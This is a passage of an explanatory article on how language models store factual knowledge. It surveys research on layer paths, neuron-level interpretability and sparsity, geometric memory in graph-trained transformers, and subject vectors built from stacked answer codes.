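Comparing relations is another way to separate storage from preparation. A layer that only prepares Merkel's vector should be needed for any question about her, while a layer that stores mother tongues should matter only for questions about language. Different relations used different sets of layers, and in some cases a continent took fewer layers than the location of a headquarters. But the ranking of relations by number of layers differed between the two models, and between first and second paths. Companies have headquarters and people have mother tongues, so the layers may also reflect the kind of subject rather than the fact about it.

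It is also unclear whether the subject's vector already contains the answer when the path ends. Locking shows that the subject's own positions need no more processing, but the word "is" still goes through every later layer, where attention heads or MLP layers could supply "German". Geva, Bastings and colleagues found heads that could do this, with weights that linked subjects to answers. The search procedure even allows an empty path, in which the bare embeddings of the name are enough and no layer has to process the subject at its own position. The model would then have to do the remaining work elsewhere.

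Other tests by Hochman and colleagues suggest that later positions depend on more than one finished vector. They inserted the vectors from the end of the path into all later layers, and vectors for Bill Gates into all earlier ones. LLaMA still answered correctly for 55.5 percent of the first paths, and Qwen for 44 percent. In the other cases, the model also needed the subject's vectors from earlier layers.

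A layer on a path can change the vector for the next layer on the path and can pass information to later positions, and a further test separated these two functions. At least one layer had to pass information to later positions in about half of LLaMA's first paths, 63.8 percent of Qwen's first paths, and over 80 percent of second paths in both models. In around 15 percent of all paths, layer 0 had to do so, although the researchers expected no attribute of the subject to be available that early.

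One possible explanation is that later positions copy parts of the name early on and do some of the retrieval themselves. If so, a path through the subject's positions leaves out part of the mechanism. The safest conclusion is that a single layer rarely turns the bare name into a usable answer. That rules out a simple lookup table in one layer, but not a table that relies on other layers to prepare the query and convert the result.

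### Contributions that add up

Researchers had long suspected that recall involves many small parts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer it neuron by neuron. Their work supported the first step of the usual account, in which the model gathers the name at its last token. But recall appeared to involve many neurons at once, and the project didn't produce a general theory of how the lookup works.

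Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda proposed in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that a model adds up several independent contributions, each of which may be too weak to produce the answer alone. Here is a simplified version for Merkel's mother tongue, with invented numbers. One contribution raises the scores of words associated with Merkel, and the other raises the scores of languages:

| Contribution | German | Berlin | French |
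|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, Angela Merkel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From the relation, mother tongue | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With either contribution alone, "German" ties with another word. If these three words were the whole vocabulary, softmax would give "German" a probability of about 49 percent. With both contributions, it rises to 91 percent.

Adding up partial contributions is different from having a backup path. A model with two complete paths to "German" can lose one and still answer, whereas losing any partial contribution makes the answer less likely. A contribution also doesn't have to store part of the fact. In the example, only the first row links Merkel to German, and the second row would be the same for any other person. Removing the second contribution would therefore make "German" less likely without changing the stored link.

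### Whether the neurons are readable

A fact that depends on many neurons could still be understandable if each neuron made a recognisable contribution. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, during a fellowship program at Anthropic. Earlier studies had mostly described neurons by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap also examined the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues called the neuron's value. They then switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers.

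In one study, researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is easier to describe by its output than by its inputs. It contributes "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. From its inputs, the neuron seems to combine two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

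But this neuron supplies a name that both answers happen to share, so it isn't an entry for either fact. Someone who identified it would learn that the model was favouring "John", but not which John or why. "Related to the fact" is also a loose criterion, because a neuron for German politics would be related to Merkel's mother tongue and to thousands of other facts. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers could use the neurons' descriptions to predict which facts a model will lose or keep when they switch off a particular group.

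Shone and Dunlap report two other results that support interpreting neurons by their outputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This may help explain why the jumps in the path search work, since layer 4 can only use the bare embeddings of "Angela Merkel" if it can process vectors from much earlier in the model.

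*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Removal would probably be difficult if many neurons supported each fact, but hidden knowledge is also compatible with a single store that the model no longer uses.

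Much smaller groups of neurons can sometimes control an answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) traced circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In another task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and steering these neurons could change the model's output.

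This is compatible with the finding that many neurons must change before a fact fails, even though the link between a city and its state is itself a fact. A strong push on a few neurons can outweigh all the others, but switching off the same few leaves the others to support the original answer.

### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has made claims about neurons across whole models, not just about how they store facts. In October 2026, its researcher Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* the working hypothesis that a network's neurons are already understandable building blocks. In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

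The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. These audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", because a negative activation adds the neuron's output vector in reverse. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

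About three weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP layers into many smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the selected experts' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent.

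Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of a model's neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the largest effect on the first model. The researchers accept that some neurons combine unrelated functions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the sparsity figures came from a single model. The reply covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixes the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measures how many neurons each model must keep per token. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models, which use their whole MLP layers on every token:

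| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Both sides can cite one of these trends as support. The number matters more than the share to a researcher who wants to follow a whole computation, and 286,000 neurons for one token is a lot to examine, even if each has a clear description.

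The comparison slightly disadvantages large models. They start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise is a smaller absolute amount, and they have to keep more of their original accuracy to stay within it. This could explain some of the increase, but probably not a factor of twenty.

The reply also adjusts the figure for Goodfire's own model, because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12 percent are enough. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective.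 inneratom-ai left this check on Goodfire's model for future work.

Whether any of these findings apply to the leading commercial models is unknown. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't check laboratories' models whose architectures are unpublished, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

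None of these counts is the number of neurons needed for one fact. The neurons that a model needs for a token also handle grammar, topic and style. Loss is also averaged over ordinary text, where most words don't depend on a rare fact, so a model could stay within the 2.9 percent limit and still lose Merkel's mother tongue and many other facts that seldom come up.

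## The view that facts are positions in a learned space

The two previous views treat a subject's vector as a kind of label that one or more layers turn into an answer. On the geometric view, the arrangement of the vectors stores the facts, and the model can compute how two entities are related from their positions.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) named this kind of storage geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Their plain-language summary uses the example of neighbouring countries. A lookup table would list each country beside its neighbours, while a geometric memory is more like an atlas, in which every country has a location, even though the training data contained only pairs of neighbours.

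### Two formulas for the same facts

Noroozizadeh and colleagues study a simplified kind of fact. There is only one relation, "is next to", so a fact is a pair of entities. The facts form a graph, with entities as nodes and facts as edges. Given a node $u$, the model has to predict a neighbour $v$. Let $f(u)[v]$ be the score the model gives to $v$, and $\Phi(u)$ the vector for $u$.

In an associative memory, a matrix connects the two vectors:

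$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(u,v)} \Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top$$

This is the outer-product memory again, with one term for every edge. The vectors are arbitrary and nearly orthogonal, so they contain no information about the graph, and the score is high only for pairs in the training data.

In a geometric memory, the matrix disappears:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

The score now depends entirely on the vectors, and it reflects how close two nodes are in the graph, even when they are several steps apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also use the term more broadly, to include cases where the geometry is in a later layer instead of the embeddings, or where the scores don't show the distances and a probe may be needed to recover them.

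### A chain of four entities

Suppose a model learns three facts: A is next to B, B is next to C, and C is next to D. The adjacency matrix of this chain has a 1 for every pair in the facts and a 0 for every other pair:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the lookup version, each entity has its own axis, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. $W$ is then the adjacency matrix. A scores 1 with B and 0 with both C and D, so the table doesn't show that C is closer to A than D is.

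The geometric version splits the matrix into patterns called eigenvectors, each with a weight called its eigenvalue. The chain has four eigenvalues: 1.618, 0.618, −0.618 and −1.618. Keep the two positive ones, whose patterns over A, B, C and D are:

- for 1.618: (0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37)
- for 0.618: (0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60)

Each entity gets two coordinates, one from each pattern. Each coordinate is the entity's value in that pattern multiplied by the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue. This puts A at (0.47, 0.47), B at (0.77, 0.29), C at (0.77, −0.29) and D at (0.47, −0.47).

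| Pair | Steps apart | Lookup score | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The facts never paired A with C, but the two have a dot product of 0.22 because they share a neighbour, B. This score is useful for working out how entities are connected, but it makes retrieval less exact, since a model could output the pair as a fact. Restoring the two negative eigenvalues would bring back the exact ones and zeros, but the scores would no longer show that A is closer to C than to D.

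This model would also predict B as its own neighbour, because B's dot product with itself is 0.67, higher than its 0.50 with A or C. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that real networks correct for this by using some of the negative patterns, which alternate in sign along a chain. This can produce a zigzag, where neighbours lie far apart and entities two steps apart lie close together. They still count this as geometric memory. When they added pairs such as "B, B" to the training data, most of the zigzagging disappeared.

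### Finding a path through 50,000 nodes

To find out whether models store facts this way, Noroozizadeh and colleagues chose a task that should defeat a lookup table. It uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. One of their graphs has 10,000 paths of six nodes each, counting the shared root, or about 50,000 nodes in all. Every node is a single token with no other meaning. The model trains on two kinds of example:

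- In an edge example, it sees a node and has to predict an adjacent one. These examples cover every edge in the graph, in both directions.
- In a path example, it sees the last node of a path, called the leaf, and has to write out the path from the root to that leaf. These examples cover 75 percent of the paths.

The test uses leaves from the other 25 percent. The model has seen each edge on those paths, but never a whole path.

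The hardest step is the first one from the root, where the model has to choose among 10,000 branches and only the leaf indicates which is right. Working backwards from the leaf would be easy, since every node has just one predecessor, but the model has to write the path forwards. It must therefore work out the entire way back before it outputs the first step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan used this graph in 2024 to show a weakness of next-token training, as *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) recounts. In their version, each prompt contains a new graph. Models soon learn to continue a path once it has begun, but they don't learn to choose the right first edge. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced this failure on graphs with as few as two paths. Training on several future tokens at once can help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that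 a model trained this way learned to work back from the end node of a small star graph in the prompt, while a model trained only on the next token did not.

Next-token training is enough when the graph is in the weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch and report up to 100 percent accuracy on unseen paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Guessing among 10,000 branches would be right 0.01 percent of the time. Mamba, which does not rely on attention, also succeeded.

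The model learned the steps of a path in no particular order. If learning the later steps had helped it learn the first, it should have learned the steps in reverse order, starting near the leaf. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also ran a version in which the path examples trained only the first step. The model still chose the right branch for unseen leaves, again with up to 100 percent accuracy.

They then tried graphs whose paths repeatedly split in two. Accuracy stayed above chance, but the task was much harder when the test paths came from branches with no training paths.

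The model needed the reversed edges on the large graphs. When trained only on forward edges, it couldn't write paths in either direction. When trained only on reversed edges, it could often trace a path back to the root in the smaller of these graphs, but it couldn't write one forwards. Language models have a similar known weakness called the reversal curse. After learning to recall B from A, they often can't recall A from B. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't know whether the missing edges damage the geometry or only the model's ability to retrieve from it. On tiny graphs, a geometry appeared even when the training data contained each edge in only one direction.

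### Why a lookup table should fail

A model using a lookup table can find the first step by looking up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on until it is one step from the root. A transformer has enough layers to do this, but learning to do it is difficult when training only reveals whether the final answer was right.

Suppose the model could choose among ten operations at each of five steps. Only one of the 100,000 possible sequences is correct, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the path. A sequence with four correct operations usually ends at the wrong node, just like one with none, so training gives no sign that the model is getting closer.

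Either feedback on intermediate steps or earlier practice on shorter paths would remove the difficulty. Earlier successes with facts stored in the weights had such help or needed only two steps. Here all paths have the same length, the test paths share no edges with the training paths, and the strictest version gives feedback only on the first step.

This argument is plausible, but no theorem covers the task. Most existing results prove that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore tested it directly. They froze the embeddings at random values, so the model could not arrange them, and trained everything else as before. The model still failed after 50,000 passes through the data, whereas a few thousand had been enough for clear gains with trainable embeddings.

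With a geometric memory, the task takes one step. If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model only has to find the neighbour of the root whose vector is closest to the leaf's. In the trained embeddings of both the transformer and Mamba, a leaf's vector was closer to that of the root's neighbour on its own path than to those of the root's neighbours on other paths.

The similarity alone doesn't prove that the model uses it, for the same reason that a successful probe doesn't. The frozen-embedding result is stronger evidence, although freezing also removes many trainable parameters. The researchers also added "pause" tokens after the leaf, which give the model extra positions to compute in. On the large graphs there was one pause for every node on the path, so the model could have retrieved the path step by step internally. However, the pauses mainly sped up learning, and the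 training gave no feedback on what happened at them. A direct test would be to replace a leaf's vector with one from another path and see whether the model switches branches.

### The memorization puzzle

A geometric map helps a model that has to find paths, but a model that only has to return the right neighbour could use a lookup table just as well. Such models form a geometry anyway, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the memorization puzzle. They consider four explanations and reject all of them.

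To test whether multi-hop supervision (the path examples) forces the model to encode distant relations, the researchers trained only on edges. The leaf and the first node of each path still had similar vectors, more clearly in Mamba than in the transformer. When they later trained the transformer on the first step of some paths, it reached high accuracy on unseen ones. The accuracy soon collapsed with further training, but its peak suggests that edge training alone had produced a usable geometry.

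Lack of capacity does not seem to explain why the model forms a geometry instead of a lookup table. According to an earlier theoretical result, an MLP layer can store roughly as many associations as the square of the number of entries in an embedding. The main model's embeddings have 384 entries, which gives room for about 147,000 associations, and the 50,000-node graph needs about 100,000, counting both directions. The researchers also trained networks on tiny graphs, including a cycle of 15 nodes and a grid of 16. With frozen embeddings and a single trainable layer, these networks learned every edge, so they were able to store a lookup table. When the embeddings were trainable, the same networks formed a geometry, even without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorising.

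The result depends on the settings, so the "tend to" in the paper's title is important. In one network on the 15-node cycle, the researchers started the embeddings with a spread of 1 instead of 0.02 and used a low learning rate. The vectors stayed nearly orthogonal, and the network learned a pure lookup table. A higher learning rate or strong weight decay brought the geometry back.

**Ease of optimisation.** Gradient descent finds the lookup table much sooner than the geometry. With frozen embeddings and a wide network, a lookup formed in two training steps, while a geometry took about 100 to 200. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for the geometry to form in that network. But the geometry took about 200 steps at both 0.01 and 0.001, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

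A model can build a lookup by storing each pair in the data separately, but to build a geometry it has to combine information from many pairs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think models often store facts as a lookup first and reorganise them later. They connect this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise.

**Brevity.** Gradient descent may prefer the shorter description of the data. A lookup table has to list a neighbour for every edge, while a geometry has to list coordinates for every node. For $|E|$ edges and $|V|$ nodes, the researchers estimate the lengths in bits as

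$$\text{lookup: } |E|\log_2|V| \qquad\qquad \text{geometry: } |V|\,m\log_2\Delta$$

where $m$ is the number of coordinates and $\Delta$ the number of positions along each. For the 15-node cycle, the lookup needs about 59 bits, or 117 if it stores both directions. A circle in two dimensions, with about half as many positions per axis as there are nodes, needs about 87. Neither has a clear advantage, and the geometry appears even when the data contain each edge only once.

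This last argument applies only to sparse graphs, which have about as many edges as nodes. In a dense graph, the lookup table gets longer with every edge, but the geometry may not need more coordinates. Real knowledge is closer to the dense case, because a person has a nationality, a language, an employer and many other attributes, and shares most of them with other people. Brevity could therefore help explain geometry in language models, even though it doesn't explain it in sparse graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether a subtler measure of simplicity would explain the geometry there too.

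### How training favours a few broad patterns

To study the geometry by itself, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed everything between the embedding and unembedding steps and made both use the same vectors. The resulting two-layer model can only compute dot products and has no matrix in which to store an ordinary lookup table. It resembles Node2Vec, an older method for turning graphs into vectors.

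Each node had a 100-dimensional vector, far larger than such small graphs require, and the model was trained only on edges. It used very few of these dimensions, laying out the 15-node cycle as a circle in a plane. This tendency to use the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues is a form of spectral bias.

Those eigenvectors hold the information about distant nodes. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself counts the two-step routes between nodes and squares every eigenvalue. In the chain, the eigenvalue 1.618 becomes 2.618 and 0.618 shrinks to 0.382. The further apart the nodes, the more the broadest pattern dominates the smaller one.

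Earlier theories explained spectral bias by some constraint, such as short vectors, regularisation or a training objective that already involves several steps. None of these applied here. To see what happens instead, let the matrix $V$ contain one row for each node's vector. Each training step changes it by

$$\Delta V = \eta\, C V, \qquad C = (T - P) + (T - P)^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $T$ contains the target probabilities, which divide each node's prediction equally among its neighbours, and $P$ contains the model's current predictions. $C$ is therefore a measure of the remaining error.

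At first the vectors are random and almost orthogonal, and if they are long enough, each node predicts mainly itself. For the chain A-B-C-D, one can then calculate the eigenvalues of $C$. Training shrinks a pattern if its eigenvalue is negative. The last column shows how much of each pattern would remain after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 if these eigenvalues stayed constant.

| Pattern over A, B, C, D | Starting eigenvalue | Left after 100 steps |
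|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal: (0.41, 0.57, 0.57, 0.41) | 0.08 | 108% |
| One end against the other: (0.57, 0.41, −0.41, −0.57) | −0.92 | 40% |
| Ends against middle: (0.57, −0.41, −0.41, 0.57) | −3.08 | 4% |
| Alternating: (0.41, −0.57, 0.57, −0.41) | −4.08 | 2% |

The pattern with nearly equal values gives little information about where a node is. The next pattern puts A, B, C and D in order along a line, and the two finer patterns almost vanish.

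In actual training, the eigenvalues of $C$ rise towards zero as the vectors become less orthogonal, and those of the broad patterns reach it first. The broad patterns then stop shrinking, while the finer ones continue to fade. In the end, $V$ contains only patterns that $C$ no longer changes, so learning stops. The top pattern is an exception, since its eigenvalue is slightly positive. If training continues too long, this pattern can dominate $V$ and make all the vectors nearly the same.

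Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this process on small graphs, but they have only a partial proof. One of its assumptions is that the softmax step preserves the eigenvectors. This seems roughly true in their experiments, but they can't yet derive it.

The account also leaves the memorization puzzle unsolved. A two-layer model has no ordinary lookup table as an alternative to the geometry, so it can't show why a deeper model learns the geometry instead. The transformer's embeddings looked like a messier version of the two-layer model's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformer combines some lookup with its geometry, and that a different design or training method could make its memory more geometric. They can't yet separate the two kinds of storage within a deep network.

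### Graphs that models memorise without a geometry

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) found much less geometry in some of the same kinds of graph. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, they trained eight-layer transformers to predict neighbours in graphs of 60 nodes. The models learned each graph almost perfectly. The researchers then used rank correlation to compare the distances between the models' final-layer vectors with the number of steps between the nodes. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

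| Graph | Trained on edges in one direction | Trained on edges in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Three neighbours per node | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | Not tested | 0.63 to 0.66 |

The small-world graph starts as a ring in which every node is connected to its four nearest neighbours, and a fifth of the connections are then moved at random.

The 0.04 for the one-way cycle is uninformative because even a model with a perfect circle would score zero. On a one-way cycle of 60 nodes, the node directly behind another is 59 steps ahead of it, yet a perfect circle would place the two side by side. The other results for chains and cycles are evidence against a simple geometry, because a straight line or a circle would have scored close to 1. The input embeddings of the one-way chain showed no more order than the final layer, so the later layer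 that Reddy and colleagues looked at does not fully explain the difference.

Some of these models may still have had a geometry that the test missed. In a zigzag, neighbours are far apart, so comparing plain distances would give a low score. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could miss some kinds of organisation. Differences in initialisation might also matter, given how easily Noroozizadeh and colleagues could turn a geometry into a lookup. Someone would have to apply both sets of tests to the same models to find out.

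Shared neighbours seem to explain Reddy and colleagues' results better than symmetry, to which they mainly attribute them. They argue that if nodes are interchangeable, the task doesn't favour one arrangement over another. But the one-way chain, which has no symmetry, scored 0.04, while a perfectly symmetric ring with four neighbours per node scored 0.56. No two nodes in the chain have the same successor, so predicting successors never pulls two vectors together. In the ring and the small-world graph, nearby nodes have several neighbours in common. Reddy and colleagues also point to this overlap when they compare the small-world graph with the three-neighbour one.

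If overlap between facts determines whether a model stores them as positions in a learned space, real-world facts should be more likely to be stored that way than the links in a bare chain. Angela Merkel, for example, shares her native language with millions of people and her former office with several. A model might still store an arbitrary fact that connects to nothing else, such as a serial number, as a lookup entry.

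### From graphs to language

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small and medium-sized models from scratch on symbols, so they have not shown that language models store ordinary facts as positions in a learned space. In real text, a name may take several tokens, and the same fact can be worded in many ways.

The closest evidence from language comes from word embeddings, which simple models learn from how often words occur together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on an earlier result that these models learn the top eigenvectors of a normalised matrix of these counts, which is similar to what the two-layer model does with a graph. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together depends largely on how far apart they are in the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses this regularity to derive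 the circles that the embeddings of the months form. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a similar derivation for hierarchies, using the finding that words occur together less often the further apart they are in a tree of concepts.

These results make a spectral account of language plausible, but they concern regular patterns across groups of words. A model could infer from the other months that April lies between March and May, but it can't infer one edge of a path-star graph from the others, which is why finding a geometry there was surprising. A comparable test for language would have to use facts that a model can't guess from the rest of its data.

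If language models had a strong geometric memory of such facts, one might also expect them to combine facts easily without writing out the steps. A typical test question is "What is the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?" Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the results on such questions as mixed, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) still treats combining stored facts as difficult for ordinary transformers. The geometry in current language models may be too weak to support this, or it may cover only some relations.

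The formula also handles only one relation, which is enough for these graphs because all their edges stand for the same one. Merkel's vector would have to be closest to "German" for a question about her mother tongue and closest to "Hamburg" for one about her birthplace, but $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$ gives each pair the same score whichever question is asked.

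## How one subject vector can carry many facts

A model could answer both questions from a single vector for Angela Merkel if that vector contained both answers and another part of the model picked out the right one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) develops this second form of the geometric view. In this account, a subject's vector is a sum of the vectors of its answers, here "German", "Hamburg" and so on, and a small MLP selects the answer that matches the relation.

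This is less like an atlas than the geometric memory of the path-star graphs is. Closeness between vectors still means something, since two people with many answers in common would have similar vectors. But the model gets its answer from what a person's vector contains, and doesn't need to compare it with nearby vectors.

### A vector made of answers

The theory covers $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where every subject, relation and answer is a single token. All the relations draw their answers from the same pool of $N$ tokens, so an answer doesn't reveal which relation it belongs to. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer can store all $NR$ facts if its vectors have

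$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

dimensions. In their construction, every possible answer has a code, a string of $6\log_2 N$ entries that are each 1 or −1. A subject's vector contains the codes of its $R$ answers one after another, followed by a 0. This is a simple kind of sum, in which each code fills its own block and adds zeros to the others. A relation's vector is all zeros except for the last entry, which is the relation's number.

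Take two relations, mother tongue (number 1) and birthplace (number 2), and shorten the codes to two entries. Let German be (1, −1) and Hamburg (−1, −1). Merkel's vector is then (1, −1, −1, −1, 0), and the model finds Merkel's mother tongue as follows:

1. Attention adds the relation's vector, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which gives (1, −1, −1, −1, 1).
2. The MLP calculates a penalty for each block, equal to twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. The penalty is 0 for the first block and 2 for the second.
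3. It moves every entry towards zero by the penalty of its block, stopping at zero. The first block stays at (1, −1) and the second becomes (0, 0).
4. It adds up the blocks and gets (1, −1), the code for German.

When the relation is birthplace, the penalties are 2 and 0, and the result is Hamburg. None of these steps is specific to Merkel, so the same MLP works for every subject whose vector has this format. In another version of the construction, $R$ attention heads, one for each relation, do the selecting, and the model needs no MLP.

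For 10,000 people and 5 relations, $\log_2 10{,}000$ is about 13.3, so each code has about 80 entries and each vector about 400. The proof uses randomly drawn codes to show that, with 80 entries per code, there is a set in which no two different codes have a dot product above about 60, while the dot product of a code with itself is 80. This argument depends on the logarithm being base 2. A natural logarithm would give shorter codes and vectors of only 277 entries, and the argument would no longer guarantee such a set.

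### The facts move into the embedding table

The model has a separate 400-dimensional vector for each person. For 10,000 people, the embedding table contains about 4 million numbers, and the 50,000 facts are now stored there. If the number of people doubles, each vector needs only 30 more entries, but the table has to more than double in size. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a model with the facts in its weights. The MLP stays small, though, which can save computation, because the model has to run every token through the whole MLP but reads only one row of the table for each token.

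This table could also be called a lookup table, since it has a row for each person that contains the answers. The main difference from the older view is that the MLP holds none of the links between subjects and answers.

### Resetting the vectors under a frozen MLP

A construction shows that a solution exists, but training might find a different one. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. They assigned the answers at random, without repeating an answer within a relation. As a control, they trained the same models with the subjects' input embeddings frozen at random values, so that training could store the facts only in the other weights.

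With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to learn every fact, even for 16 relations. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 dimensions for that case, which is sufficient but not the minimum. With frozen embeddings, 16 relations required 512 dimensions.

The required dimension also grew differently in the two kinds of model. For 8 relations, the researchers varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 and looked for the smallest dimension that gave 95 percent accuracy. With trainable embeddings, each doubling of the subjects added a roughly constant number of dimensions, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings and an MLP of fixed width, each doubling roughly doubled the dimension. The frozen models also have fewer trainable parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that one kind of storage is more efficient.

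More direct evidence comes from reading and changing the vectors. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from the subjects' embeddings to the vectors of the answers. The maps found the right answer almost every time for subjects not used in the fitting, provided the model had enough dimensions. Maps from the frozen embeddings did no better than chance. The researchers then used the maps to calculate the smallest change to a subject's vector that should change one answer, as if giving Merkel a new birthplace but the same mother tongue. The model generally gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others.

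The most convincing test replaced all the facts at once. After training, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the whole model and drew new random answers for every subject. They used the linear maps to calculate the vector each subject would need to encode its new answers, and put these vectors into the embedding table. The frozen MLP had not been trained on the new facts, but it still answered with substantial accuracy. In the control, whose MLP had learned particular subjects and answers, the same procedure gave results near chance.

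This experiment reverses the one in which Garcia and colleagues replaced the MLP and kept the rest. Evidently a transformer can store its facts in either place, and the training set-up strongly influences which one it uses. Neither experiment settles what happens in a language model, which has many layers and in which both the embeddings and the MLPs are trainable.

The two kinds of storage also lead to different errors. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave a model with 16 relations only 48 dimensions, it answered 59 percent of the questions correctly. In 84 percent of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, like "Hamburg" for Merkel's mother tongue. For a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the figure was 39 percent, and for random errors it would be 0.4 percent. A similar comparison might help identify the kind of storage in a real model, but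 it would need relations with the same type of answer, such as birthplace and place of death, because a language model is unlikely to name a city when asked for a language, however it stores the facts.

### Questions that combine several facts

The stacked vector contains only a subject's own answers, so it can't directly give the birthplace of Merkel's husband. That question takes two hops, from Merkel to her husband and from him to his birthplace. With $R$ relations, each subject has $R^k$ possible $k$-hop questions, so 5 relations give 25 two-hop questions and 625 four-hop questions.

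Ravfogel and colleagues give two constructions for a model that must answer immediately. One is a lookup table with a neuron for every pair of subject and relation, repeated in each of $k$ layers. The other stores the answers to all $R^k$ questions in the subject's vector in advance, and each layer then discards the branches that don't match the next relation. In a third construction, the model writes out the intermediate answers and needs only one layer. The table shows their formulas applied to four-hop questions about 10,000 subjects with 5 relations. The codes are shorter than before because these constructions number the subjects in plain binary, which takes 14 digits.

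| Construction | Layers | Vector length | Neurons for lookup or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in every layer | 4 | 25 | 50,000 per layer |
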